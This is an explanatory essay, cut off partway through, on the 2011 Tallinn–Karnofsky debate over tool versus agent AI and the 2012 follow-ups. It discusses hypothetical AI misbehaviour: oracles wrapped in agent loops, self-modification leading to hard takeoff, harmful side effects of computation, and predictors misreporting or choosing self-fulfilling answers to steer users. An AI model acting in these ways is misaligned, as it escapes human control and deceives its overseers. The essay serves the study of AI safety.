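# The 2011 Tallinn–Karnofsky exchange on tool AI and agent AI

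## How the 2011 conversation began and what it was about

In May and June 2011 Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn argued, first by phone and then by email, about the design of very capable artificial intelligence (AI). Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that if people could build a machine that works out the consequences of any action, they could have it report its findings and leave the acting to them. He thought this weakened the case for donating to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, was one of the institute's donors and thought the case for donating held.

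Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) agreed on 24 June to make the exchange public, and GiveWell put the transcript on its website that summer, though the exact day is unclear. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern dates Karnofsky's discussion of the exchange to July 2011. A notice on the forum LessWrong, *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011), was up by 29 August.

### Why a charity evaluator was asking

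AI was an odd subject for GiveWell. As GiveWell (2012) told its board, it had until then looked for "proven cost-effective" giving, where evidence lets a donor be fairly confident that each dollar will do a lot of good. A group preparing for a technology that nobody had built could not offer such evidence. But GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute, and in June 2010 Karnofsky answered them briefly in a GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010). He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, and he meant to learn more. In the comments he explained part of his reluctance. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number. But he distrusted stories that had no serious evidence behind them and stakes so large that giving seemed required anyway, a problem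 philosophers call Pascal's Mugging.

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme, and others at the institute. It was spending about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, $250,000 of it from the investor Peter Thiel. One of its main theoretical questions was how a machine could keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal. Karnofsky granted that a badly designed AI could threaten human existence, but he doubted that this particular work would help. He gave his own intuitions little weight because he knew little about AI research. He looked instead to people who should know more about it, and most of them seemed to ignore the institute or disagree with it.

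The institute's staff answered by naming Thiel and Tallinn. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found none. Karnofsky had not known of Tallinn's support, and said that talking with Tallinn might change his mind.

### The terms

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system at least as good as people at every kind of intellectual task. The programs of 2011 were narrow, each handling a single task such as playing chess or finding driving routes. A utility function ranks possible outcomes by giving each one a score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, feared an AGI that would skillfully pursue a utility function that left out something people care about. Friendly AI is his term for an AGI designed to have goals that match what people value.

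A hard takeoff is a rise in an AI's abilities to far above human level, too fast for people to react. In the version that most concerned the institute, a program improves its own code, the better program makes further improvements, and so on. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated in late 2008 whether AIs could improve themselves this way.

Karnofsky (2012), written a year after the exchange, gives the clearest account of tools and agents. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. An agent then carries out that action. A tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well, and a person decides what to do. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and people at the institute often pictured it as a confined agent. Karnofsky later insisted that his tool was different, with no goals to restrain,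 while Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) classified it among "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". In May 2011, Tallinn and Karnofsky both still used "oracle" for what Karnofsky would later call a tool.

### The call of 10 May 2011

Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, also took part in the call. The published record is a paraphrase that Karnofsky and Tallinn both edited, so its wording may differ from what anyone said on the phone. One difference troubled Karnofsky. He remembered Tallinn saying that it was very important to prevent a hard takeoff if at all possible, but in the edited version Tallinn only called for thinking about all the forms one could take. Tallinn replied that he had been trying to be precise, and that hard takeoffs are dangerous because nobody can correct or reverse them.

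Karnofsky began with what the institute had produced. Tallinn said he knew only part of its research, and that its greatest contribution was pointing out the problem. He wanted it to build tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if its behaviour strayed from what its makers expected. Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed. Tallinn accepted the comparison but said it did not move him, because he put the probability "of us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. He did not explain how he reached that figure. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, for whom a badly timed search for a cure is still better than doing nothing. He also put the probability of a hard takeoff this century in double digits, and suggested that people who disagreed should spend a day or so going through the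 evidence together.

Tallinn then compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, but neither Amodei nor Karnofsky accepted the analogy. Amodei thought it assumed far too much knowledge. There might be no bomb, or it might look unlike what they expected, and their attempts to defuse it might set it off. He suspected that the categories of friendly and unfriendly AI would not apply to whatever happened. Karnofsky was willing to suppose that there was a bomb, but one that nobody in the room understood, and that a bomb squad might or might not be on its way. In that case, he argued, the people in the room might have nothing useful to tell the squad, and they could be working on other problems.

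Tallinn replied that intelligence is plainly explosive, since human intelligence has transformed the planet in 100,000 years, and that the burden of proof therefore lay with those who said the institute's work could not be useful. This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that there may be no danger. It is a much weaker answer to Amodei's other worry, that well-meant work could make things worse, because the size of a danger is not evidence that a particular precaution helps.

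Late in the call, Karnofsky raised the question that took over the correspondence. He argued that if a computer can calculate what the world will look like after each possible action, its designers can have it report the result instead of acting on it, and he saw no reason why this should be infeasible. Tallinn answered that a powerful enough machine might do harm while calculating, for example by turning the whole planet into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. Similarly, people have wiped out many species as a side effect of pursuing other things. He added that side effects become very hard to rule out if the system can inspect and rewrite its own source code, and the institute was working on the decision theory for that case.

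Karnofsky thought the reply was fair but that it required a donor to believe that a hard takeoff would happen and that it would take one specific form, a computer rewriting its own code. Tallinn conceded that a hard takeoff could take other forms that the institute's current work did not address. He gave the example of a group of scientists whose minds had been copied into computers and who then built an AGI at superhuman speed.

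### Would better tools make the work moot?

Karnofsky also made an argument that did not depend on whether an oracle would be safe. He said on the call that in any field, he expected a human working with a computer to surpass human ability before a computer did so alone. This included the study of intelligence, so by the time anyone could build an AGI, researchers would probably have ways of thinking about it that made the institute's work obsolete. It also included the invention of very powerful technologies, and whoever controlled one of those might change the world so much that the work no longer mattered. Amodei added that a company like Google or Facebook might soon change everyone's idea of what an intelligent system is. Tallinn thought that kind of surprise was more likely to come from neuroscientists and AGI startups. He agreed that they could make the institute's work moot, but he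 thought the stakes were so high that the chance they would not still justified the work.

On 15 June Karnofsky put the point more strongly. He argued that a human team equipped with AI could seize the world's resources and stop all rival projects, or it could work on the institute's own questions and quickly find everything the institute had found and far more. Anyone developing knowledge that would be useless until society could build an AGI was therefore "almost guaranteeing" that a better tool would overtake that work. On 21 June Tallinn objected to the talk of guarantees. He said an asteroid might hit the earth that afternoon, but nobody plans around that possibility without an estimate of its probability. He wanted a plausible account of how such a team would come to exist and take over the institute's subject, because most developers of narrow AI he had met were unaware of safety questions,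 and those who were aware had often learned of them through the institute. He also gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, which he considered too high to justify waiting.

The same day, Karnofsky replied that Tallinn's estimate did not sound unreasonable. He had used "far" to mean technologically far, in that many revolutionary narrow AIs would come before AGI, even if AGI was less than 20 years off. One might be a "philosopher AI" that was superhuman only at philosophy. Another, built for psychology and the social sciences, might show that a theory of Friendliness would have almost no effect on what the eventual builders of AGI did.

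This argument is stronger on the philosopher AI than on world conquest. If a team conquers the world, the institute's papers may well become irrelevant, but that is hardly a reason to relax, and a commenter under the LessWrong notice pointed out that controlling the world gives no insight into what to do with it. The philosopher AI case depends on the tool arriving some time before AGI, and on people caring enough about the problem to use that time. Tallinn's remark about unaware developers bears on exactly this, and Karnofsky had no direct answer to it.

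### Three scenarios for an oracle

Two days after the call, Karnofsky argued by email that a fast takeoff could produce nothing but an oracle. He wrote that arithmetic was a simpler example of this than an elaborate story about uploaded scientists. Once people had worked out how to make a computer do arithmetic, computers surpassed them practically overnight, without having to rewrite themselves. They followed procedures that people already understood, only faster and more reliably. If researchers came to understand equally well how to turn data into predictions, they could program a machine to calculate and report the likely results of different courses of action, using the hardware it already had.

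Tallinn thanked him for "a scenario that i hadn't even considered". It left him with two questions. How powerful could such a system be, and would its algorithm be easier to devise than a self-improvement cycle that people could start and then watch? On 13 May he wrote that he had worked out the answer, and divided the possibilities into three:

1. The oracle cannot predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. In that case it is not really more powerful than its creators, and there has been no takeoff.
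2. The oracle can predict those effects better than its developers can, and goes on to make the changes. This is the classic hard takeoff.
3. The oracle could come up with improvements to itself but does not make them, because protective mechanisms limit its use of resources or its ability to examine itself.

Tallinn said that an oracle that does not modify itself is inherently unstable because it could be connected to what he called a "master" program. This program is a simple loop that queries the oracle for the best next step towards some measurable goal, carries out that step, and repeats. In his example, the loop repeatedly queries the oracle about which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the earth's atmosphere. The oracle still only answers questions, and the loop needs no intelligence of its own, but together they behave as an agent. Someone could connect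 them on purpose, or a bug could do it.

Karnofsky agreed with the analysis but could not see why the oracle would need protective mechanisms. He pictured a two-line program that passes some data and a hypothetical action to a prediction function and prints the result. No part of it would work toward improving itself. If the function predicted the way humans do, but with better hardware and more data, the program would seem to be an AGI. He also thought it would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about someone connecting it to a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of an AI that pursues a pointless goal at everyone's expense. He did not expect research on Friendliness to make much difference in either case.

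On 15 May Tallinn withdrew the protective mechanisms. In his corrected version, the oracle does not improve itself "for whatever reason", perhaps only because it has no drive to. He said this setup was still unstable and could end badly in two ways. The master program could request improvements to the oracle's code and install them, which would bring back the hard takeoff, or it could change the future irreversibly by some other route, as in the oxygen example. He thought Karnofsky's would-be conqueror was also possible, but that such a person might destroy the world by accident, through a bug in the master program or an ambiguous question.

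Both men thought this oracle was dangerous. Karnofsky worried about a user who got what he asked for, and his remedy was checks on people. Tallinn worried that it would take little to turn the oracle into an agent, and that a request could easily go wrong even when the user knew what he wanted.

Tallinn also conceded that once the world had such an oracle, research on Friendliness would probably not help much. Before then, it could help by making it more likely that someone would build a Friendly AI first. The value of the research therefore depended largely on which kind of AGI would arrive first, and Tallinn expected the self-improving kind, because developers could use each early version to build the next. Karnofsky's intuition was the opposite. He argued that a chess program can learn by trial and error because its makers can simulate chess perfectly, but nobody can simulate the whole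 world for an AGI to practise in. To tell a program which changes to its own code count as improvements in general intelligence, its makers would already have to understand general intelligence, and with that understanding they could build the reporting machine directly. He also denied that ambiguous wishes were much of a problem for a machine designed only to report, and compared it to Google Maps to explain why.

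## The "Google Maps AGI" and Tallinn's objections

On 15 May Karnofsky described how he expected people to use an AGI. The user states a goal, such as a destination in Google Maps or, in Karnofsky's example for the AI, becoming powerful. The program returns instructions for reaching the goal and something like a route map showing what would happen on the way and at the end. The user can then add a constraint or change the goal, much as a driver can insist on a certain road, and the program revises its instructions. It does nothing else, just as Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects it to one. Karnofsky thought making that connection was neither easy nor tempting "to any reasonable person". He and Tallinn were soon calling the design GMAGI, and argued about it until 24 June.

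### The design as a program

On 18 May Karnofsky wrote the idea out in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. It works like this:

1. `construct_utility_function` turns the user's request into a utility function. Karnofsky assumed it would be about as good as a person at understanding what a speaker wants.
2. A loop goes through a fixed list of all possible actions. For each one, `prediction_function` takes the action and a fixed body of data, larger than any human could process, and returns the likely outcome.
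3. The utility function scores that outcome. If the score beats the best one so far, the program keeps the action as its new leader.
4. When the list runs out, `report` displays the leading action. It breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

In symbols, let A be the list of actions, D the data and U the utility function. The program finds

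a* = the action a in A with the highest U(prediction(a, D))

and then runs report(a*). Karnofsky thought that only `prediction_function` needed to do anything beyond the abilities of the people and computers of 2011.

Suppose a health officer asks how to prevent the most malaria deaths in a district. The score is the number of deaths prevented.

| Candidate action | Score for the first request | Score once the fishery must survive |
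|---|---|---|
| Hand out bed nets | 400 | 400 |
| Spray houses | 350 | 350 |
| Drain the wetland | 600 | 0 |

The loop first selects the nets, at 400, keeps them over spraying, and then replaces them with draining, at 600. The display shows that draining would also destroy a fishery that feeds the nearby villages. The officer had not thought of this, so she adds a constraint and reruns the program, which now selects the nets.

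A programmer could turn this tool into an agent by changing only the last line, from report(a*) to execute(a*). The predictions and scores would be the same, but the digging would start before the officer had heard about the fishery.

Karnofsky gave the same answer to Yudkowsky's "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", which Tallinn had cited. The essay argues that a literal wish leaves out most of what the wisher cares about. Karnofsky accepted this for a machine that brings about outcomes, but argued that when a machine only reports, a misunderstood wish produces a bad suggestion, which the user can reject. That works if the display includes the fishery. In the LessWrong discussion under *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a commenter objected that specifying which facts the machine should predict is just as hard. Draining a wetland changes thousands of things, and something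 has to select the few that the officer would want to know about.

Another objection in the same thread was that there are too many possible complex designs for a mere predictor to check them all. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10^20 versions, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3,000 years. A working GMAGI would have to search selectively, so `prediction_function` is not the only hard part of the program.

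### Hidden goals and hard questions

Karnofsky wrote the pseudocode in reply to an email of 17 May, in which Tallinn doubted that anyone could easily separate programs that report from programs that maximise something. Tallinn suggested that an oracle might have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true, and might also have instrumental goals, because nearly every AI system contains parts that maximise some quantity. He concluded that a safe AGI, and every part of it, should aim for enough of a quantity instead of as much as possible, and should have little contact with its environment. He thought only developers who cared about safety would build one this way, since a maximiser is easier to write.

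Karnofsky said that people connected with the institute had often made this argument to him, but that it had never made sense to him except for programs designed to rewrite their own code or collect their own data. He asked which function in his outline worried Tallinn.

This is a good reply as far as the visible lines of code go. The loop maximises only in the sense that it picks the largest number from a list and stops. Nothing in it would make the program change the world to get larger numbers. But the outline doesn't specify how `prediction_function` works, and Tallinn's worry applies there too.

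Tallinn's email also contained a test for anyone who believed they had designed a safe oracle, which was to consider what it would do with a really hard question. One of his examples was the unsolved problem of whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Tallinn assumed that the oracle would prefer a future in which it had the answer, would have powerful parts working towards that future, and might know physics better than people do. He wanted the designer to explain what guaranteed that the computation would have no harmful side effects.

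Karnofsky answered in one line: "Sounds reasonable for one who is worried that their Oracle is unsafe." He could be brief because he rejected Tallinn's first assumption. If GMAGI has no preference about the future, a hard question only makes it run for a long time, like any other program with too much to calculate. But a predictor able to handle such problems would probably have to decide what to calculate next and how much memory and time to use. Karnofsky never explained how it would make those decisions, or what would limit them to the machine's own resources.

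### The four questions of 25 May

On 25 May Tallinn replied that his concern was `prediction_function`, and he sent four questions. He borrowed some terms from a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing. Besides oracles, Bostrom described genies, which fulfil wishes, and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world.

Tallinn first asked whether GMAGI would need a full oracle inside it. He reasoned that if an oracle could answer some questions that GMAGI could not, GMAGI would make poor predictions wherever those questions mattered. Karnofsky had been thinking of GMAGI as a form of oracle and was not sure what Tallinn meant.

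Tallinn then asked whether it would be trivial to turn GMAGI into a genie or a sovereign by adding his master program. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." He thought a program that could only send data packets might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human. He knew the argument that a smarter machine would find a way to overpower people, as people had found ways to kill elephants, and thought it was probably right.

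This was a large concession, and people who design pure predictors today make it too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that only estimates probabilities. The paper warns that a user could turn this AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and using outside software to carry out the answers. If GMAGI is that easy to convert into an agent, it is safe only as long as its owners choose not to convert it.

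Tallinn also asked about competition. If several groups had GMAGIs, each would have strong reasons to improve its GMAGI's predictions, cut the time the machine spent waiting for people, and sabotage its rivals. Karnofsky agreed but did not think it mattered much. He expected the first reckless and unethical person who switched on a GMAGI to win, because a one-day head start would be enough to develop superweapons and stop everyone else.

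That reply addresses sabotage but not delay. A well-intentioned group could also find that its staff were the slowest part of the system and speed it up by letting the program carry out more of its own plans. Gwern later made this pressure central to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

Karnofsky still considered a greedy or malicious user the main danger, and thought GMAGI would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks. He imagined that, as a greedy owner, he would try to take control of the world directly and would not want to let the AGI loose at all. If he tried self-modification at all, he would run a loop that changed `prediction_function` and then calculated a plan for taking over. The loop would repeat until the plan was fast and reliable enough, then display it.

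But in this loop the predictor is repeatedly rewritten while its owner waits for a plan, which is much of what Tallinn feared about a hard takeoff. Karnofsky's imagined villain still controls the final action but no longer controls the program that recommends it.

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about the greedy user. One doubted that anybody could build an AI that gave its owner significant power without first solving the problem of specifying wishes. Another suggested Page and Brin, Google's founders, as counterexamples.

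### Could GMAGI improve itself?

Tallinn's remaining question was whether a developer who did not care about safety would find it easiest to make GMAGI more powerful by asking it to improve its own code. Karnofsky thought this was probably not the case, because an owner would want weapons and medical advances as soon as possible and would first see whether the existing GMAGI could deliver them.

He also doubted that GMAGI could improve itself. He expected people to arrive at `prediction_function` by working out how humans predict and running the same method on better hardware. Evolution had developed that method through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and GMAGI would have no such process. So it might be able to cure every disease and still be unable to find changes that it knew would improve its predictions in every domain.

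On 26 May Tallinn replied that he was trying to show that GMAGI had to be either a narrow AI or an oracle in disguise. If it was a narrow AI, it was safe only because it was far below human level in some crucial respect, such as programming or predicting people. If it was an oracle, it seemed safe only because he and Karnofsky were picturing it at work in a narrow domain. Karnofsky's answers made Tallinn think it was a narrow AI.

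Karnofsky disagreed, writing on 15 June that GMAGI could be fully general and still gain little from working on its own algorithm. He also did not think that failing to predict individual people would make it narrow, since people are much smarter than insects but cannot predict an insect very precisely. He added that even if GMAGI could improve itself, its owner could decide not to let it.

Tallinn conceded the definition, and from 21 June both men treated GMAGI as a full AGI that could do every intellectual task, including programming, better than the best human teams. But he did not believe that human prediction was hard to improve on. He argued that human cognition evolved recently and so is probably far from optimal. It developed from unsuitable materials, under selection for the survival of genes rather than for clear thinking. A machine would also have abilities that people lack, such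 as following extremely long chains of inference.

Karnofsky replied that a pure copy of the human algorithm, running on a computer, would already be free of the biases and have the extra abilities. He accepted the points about recency and materials but was unsure whether they outweighed evolution's head start. In the end he gave a "substantial probability" both to GMAGI being able to improve its algorithm and to it being unable to. One LessWrong commenter thought the issue made little difference, since machines do not have to fit through a human pelvis or run at the speed of neurons, and noted that much of the progress in machine prediction had not come from copying people.

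Karnofsky allowed that GMAGI might well be able to improve itself, so his case depended on what developers would do with it. Tallinn pointed out that software teams are always looking for programming talent and would be tempted to use an unfinished AGI as a programmer. Karnofsky expected them to do so in clearly safe ways. For example, they might ask it for possible improvements and consider each one, as a driver considers a route. A LessWrong reader replied that people may be unable to tell which improvements are unsafe. Unlike a driver looking at a bad route, a programmer may not recognise a bad change to a mind more capable than her own.

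### The rug

On 22 June Tallinn called the prediction function "a rug" under which all the potential problems were swept. GMAGI was by definition an AGI, so this function had to contain most of what makes an AGI powerful, and naming it did not show that it was harmless.

Karnofsky answered that a computer comparing several courses of action must be able to estimate the results of each without carrying it out. People do this whenever they think ahead. He pictured a mathematical formula that turned data and an action into a prediction, and he did not see how calculating that prediction could interfere with the world.

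Karnofsky was right that a machine can predict an action without taking it, but Tallinn was asking what else the machine might do while working out the prediction. A LessWrong commenter made this worry more concrete, arguing that Karnofsky seemed to assume GMAGI would already have an algorithm for every possible question. The commenter gave this about a 1% chance and thought GMAGI was much more likely to write and run new code for new problems. Something would then have to determine how GMAGI wrote that code and what resources the code could use, and limiting this looked to the commenter like the kind of work the institute did.

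*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for a predictor much like Karnofsky's. It describes a training process that never rewards the predictor for what happens after people receive its answers, and proves that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among possible predictors, and nothing in the training favours them.

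This supports Karnofsky's belief that a predictor without goals is possible. It also supports Tallinn's demand for a demonstration, because Bengio and colleagues think ordinary training methods can give a system goals nobody specified. Their argument that their own predictor would not acquire such goals depends on a special training process and a list of assumptions. Their guarantees do not cover cases where people misuse an honest predictor or build it into an agent.

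### When an answer changes what it predicts

The most interesting objection on LessWrong, which Tallinn had not made, came from a commenter who asked what the AI predicts for each possible answer. If it predicts the consequences of giving each answer and then picks the answer with the best consequences, it is choosing its actions by their effects. That makes it an agent, even though its only actions are answers.

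One reading of Karnofsky's pseudocode avoids this. In the malaria example, the program scores what happens if someone drains the wetland, not what happens if the display recommends draining it. If it scored the display, a misleading report could get the highest score by persuading the officer to drain the wetland without mentioning the fishery. But for many plans, the program cannot separate the effects of the plan from the effects of displaying it, because the outcome depends on who reads the report and how they react.

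Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle answers 10%, the startup gets less money and effort and 10% proves correct, but an answer of 90% would also prove correct. Accuracy alone gives the oracle no basis for preferring either answer, yet its answer decides the company's fate. Heitzig writes that "choosing among them is an act" when several answers would make themselves true.

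*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking how likely an event would be if the answer had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. Heitzig objects that this gives the probability for a situation that won't occur, since the founder is going to read the answer. Heitzig instead proposes reporting a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, so that the oracle has nothing left to decide. This can make the answer much less useful. In a worked version of the startup case, one such rule returns the whole range from 10% to 90%.

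A planning tool has a further problem, because it predicts the results of several actions and the user then picks one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a predictor can influence that choice by misreporting. For example, a system that had learned to keep its accuracy record high could make a plan with uncertain results look bad so that nobody tried it. GMAGI would have no incentive to do this if it were the indifferent formula Karnofsky imagined, but that again depends on the details his description leaves out.

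### Too many ANDs

By 22 June Tallinn was willing to say that GMAGI was possible, "just like an asteroid strike is". He said that to use it as an argument against the institute's work, Karnofsky would have to show four things:

1. GMAGI is overwhelmingly likely to be the first AGI.
2. People are very unlikely to use it, by accident or on purpose, to create another AGI.
3. Its prediction function has no side effects.
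4. No significant part of the institute's current work applies to it.

Karnofsky believed the first claim. He argued that nearly all existing software makes predictions and suggestions for people, and acts only when people connect it to something that acts. He took this as the default for AGI and thought that anyone who expected something different should explain why. He thought that he and Tallinn simply had different intuitions about the second claim, and he answered the third by repeating that prediction was a straightforward calculation. He agreed with the fourth, which Tallinn had said was probably true if the other three were.

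Two days later Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as the claim that, barring disasters, there was at least a 99% probability that the first AGI would be GMAGI, *and* that it would have no side effects, *and* that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn himself put the probability under 10% based on the "too many ANDs" heuristic alone, and probably under 1% after weighing other evidence.

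If the three conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 99.7% for all three to reach 99%. For a total of 10%, each needs only about 46%, so someone who gives each condition roughly even odds will end up near Tallinn's first figure. Having three conditions does not by itself make the total that low, since three at 90% each still give 73%. The conditions may also not be independent. A team careful enough to build a tool first might also be careful about side effects and about what it built next, which would make the joint probability higher than simple multiplication suggests.

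Karnofsky said the restatement was not exactly his position, but perhaps close enough for the time being. He also replied that any prediction can be rephrased as a long string of conjunctions. He thought instead that the institute's work would be useful only if many questionable things were all true, some of which he had already pointed out on the call.

Karnofsky then clarified that GMAGI took up most of the probability he gave to AGI scenarios, but he thought two other possibilities were much more likely: that narrow AI would make the institute's work moot, or that "we just have the whole framework wrong" and the discussion would look silly in 50 years. He therefore needed much less confidence in GMAGI than Tallinn's 99%, since he could be wrong about it and still doubt the value of the institute's work.

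Tallinn and Karnofsky also disagreed about the source of their disagreement. Karnofsky thought it had little to do with computer science and came from philosophical questions, such as how to handle low probabilities and conjunctions, and from differing intuitions about how people would use an AI. Tallinn saw little value in that analysis, partly because he had deliberately left many of Karnofsky's points unanswered to keep the discussion focused. He thought the concrete disagreement they had found about the probability of GMAGI was enough to explain why they valued the institute differently, and he suggested listing the arguments for and against each part of the scenario.

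Karnofsky's diagnosis fits the argument about how greedy users and careful developers would behave, but not the argument about `prediction_function`. That argument was about a technical question, whether a program can predict as well as an AGI without choosing its own computations, writing its own code or acquiring goals. In 2011, neither he nor Tallinn had a prediction function to examine.

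## Karnofsky's 2012 critique, Yudkowsky's reply and Karnofsky's change of mind

On 11 May 2012, a year after the phone call, Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute. His post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, referred readers to the exchange with Tallinn for a longer but, he thought, less clear account of some of his views. He reused the comparison with Google Maps from that exchange, along with the claim that ordinary software advises people instead of acting for them and the expectation that better tools would overtake the institute's work. In 2011 he had argued mainly that the work would prove useless. He still thought this likely, but now added that if the work affected the risk of human extinction at all, it would increase that risk, because the institute was encouraging people to build agents.

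In Objection 1 he estimated a greater than 90% chance that a Friendly AI would lead to an outcome as bad as an unfriendly one would, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked its design. In Objection 3 he gave similar odds that the institute's idea of Friendliness would prove meaningless or irrelevant. He also criticised the institute's thin record of achievements and endorsements, its staff's unproven belief in their own rationality, and its loss of $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080.

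Objection 2 was the argument about tools.

### Display or execute

Karnofsky now reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to one instruction. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a fixed data set D. The agent's next instruction is to execute A, and the tool's is to summarise the calculation for its user.

*Tools versus agents* (2012), a LessWrong post published five days later, illustrates the idea with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. If killing everyone scores higher, an agent does it, while a tool displays both plans and a person can choose the other one.

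This works only if programmers can separate the calculation from the execution. Karnofsky thought they could do so in most or all modern software. Watson, IBM's quiz program, ran as an agent on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily display its top candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence in general involves scoring possible actions before taking any.

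Karnofsky insisted that his tool was different from the confined oracle that people at the institute usually pictured. He also distinguished it from an AI whose utility function favored helpful answers, since he thought such a function would probably be as hard to design as a Friendly one. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone about the ranking. He thought people could even use a tool to develop a Friendly agent, by testing possible utility functions on it and inspecting the resulting plans.

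Karnofsky complained that the institute had published practically nothing about this idea. The closest he had found was Yudkowsky's essay "Dreams of Friendliness", which argues that an AI needs goals just to decide how to think, since it has to choose what to learn and pick an answer from all possible responses. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it failed to address the example of modern software, which searches for answers without having goals. That is true of a route finder, but a route finder does not have to choose what to learn next. Tallinn had pressed the same worry about the prediction function, and Karnofsky still had no detailed answer.

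Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded the complaint about publications in a comment that Karnofsky printed at the top of the post. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the objections were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", and he put the tool argument in the second group.

### Self-improvement, data and races

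Most people who doubted that AGI would be a tool had given Karnofsky one of three reasons. Many thought that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that self-improving programs had not led to many "explosions" so far. He added that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds, or up to a set level of intelligence, and produce a new tool. Such a limit would prevent runaway self-improvement, but it would not control what changed in each round, so someone would still have to check that the result was a tool.

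Others worried that a tool would need to gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky's definition deals with this quite well. The tool takes its data as fixed, perhaps with a few simple, safe actions for getting more, such as Google queries. If it needs anything else, it outputs a request explaining what it needs and why. He added that people could give the tool more freedom over time by no longer reviewing its requests in areas where the process had proved reliable. This is sensible engineering, but it also gradually turns the tool into an agent.

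The last reason was that developers would build agents to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky replied that developers this reckless would be ignoring the conventional wisdom about letting computers act in the world, and would be unlikely to delay their work to implement a theory of Friendliness. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

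Muehlhauser doubted that such measures would work. In the comments under his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he argued that governments can track the rare materials and heavy equipment that nuclear weapons require, but that AI research requires only "a few computers". He added that it is hard to tell whether the code on a computer is dangerous. He was right about the code, but the most capable systems now need huge data centres, which are much easier to find. Neither man considered a cautious team that feels it has to hurry. Such a team might well use a theory of Friendliness if it had one.

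### Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response. Muehlhauser designated three texts totaling 13,940 words. The one about tool AI was Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, from June 2012.

Yudkowsky denied that a tool would make the institute's expertise useless, and compared the idea to supposing that an expert in optimising orange sales could not help a company that sold bananas. He argued that a safe tool and a safe agent would be much more alike on the inside than on the outside. Both would need a model of the world, for example, and a way to find the user within that model. Ruling out self-modification would remove only part of the work.

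He faulted Tallinn for apparently not contesting this in 2011, which is only partly fair. Tallinn had conceded part of the point, with qualifications, but he argued in his email of 17 May (in Karnofsky and Tallinn) that the institute's work was relevant to the "Google Maps AGI". He said that somebody had to study how likely such a system was and how it would behave, that the institute could make the system's developers more likely to care about safety, and that they would benefit from safety tools.

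Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here, since deciding whether a tool is safe takes much of the knowledge he described. That is a reason to have such experts, but it does not resolve Karnofsky's doubts about whether the institute had them. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and Karnofsky's whole proposal depends on that gain.

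#### Finding a plan

The pseudocode of 2011 tries every possible action. Yudkowsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't, and said that he would start designing it with A* search, a standard method that explores the most promising routes first. For each place n that it reaches, A* adds the cost of getting there, g(n), to an estimate of the cost still to come, h(n). It continues from the place with the lowest total:

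f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

If h never overestimates, A* finds the fastest route. When the search takes too long, a programmer can multiply h by a weight w greater than 1. The search then usually finishes sooner, but the route may take up to w times as long as the best one. With w = 1.5 and a best route of 100 minutes, a driver could get a route of 150 minutes. The route she gets depends on the details of the search as well as on her request.

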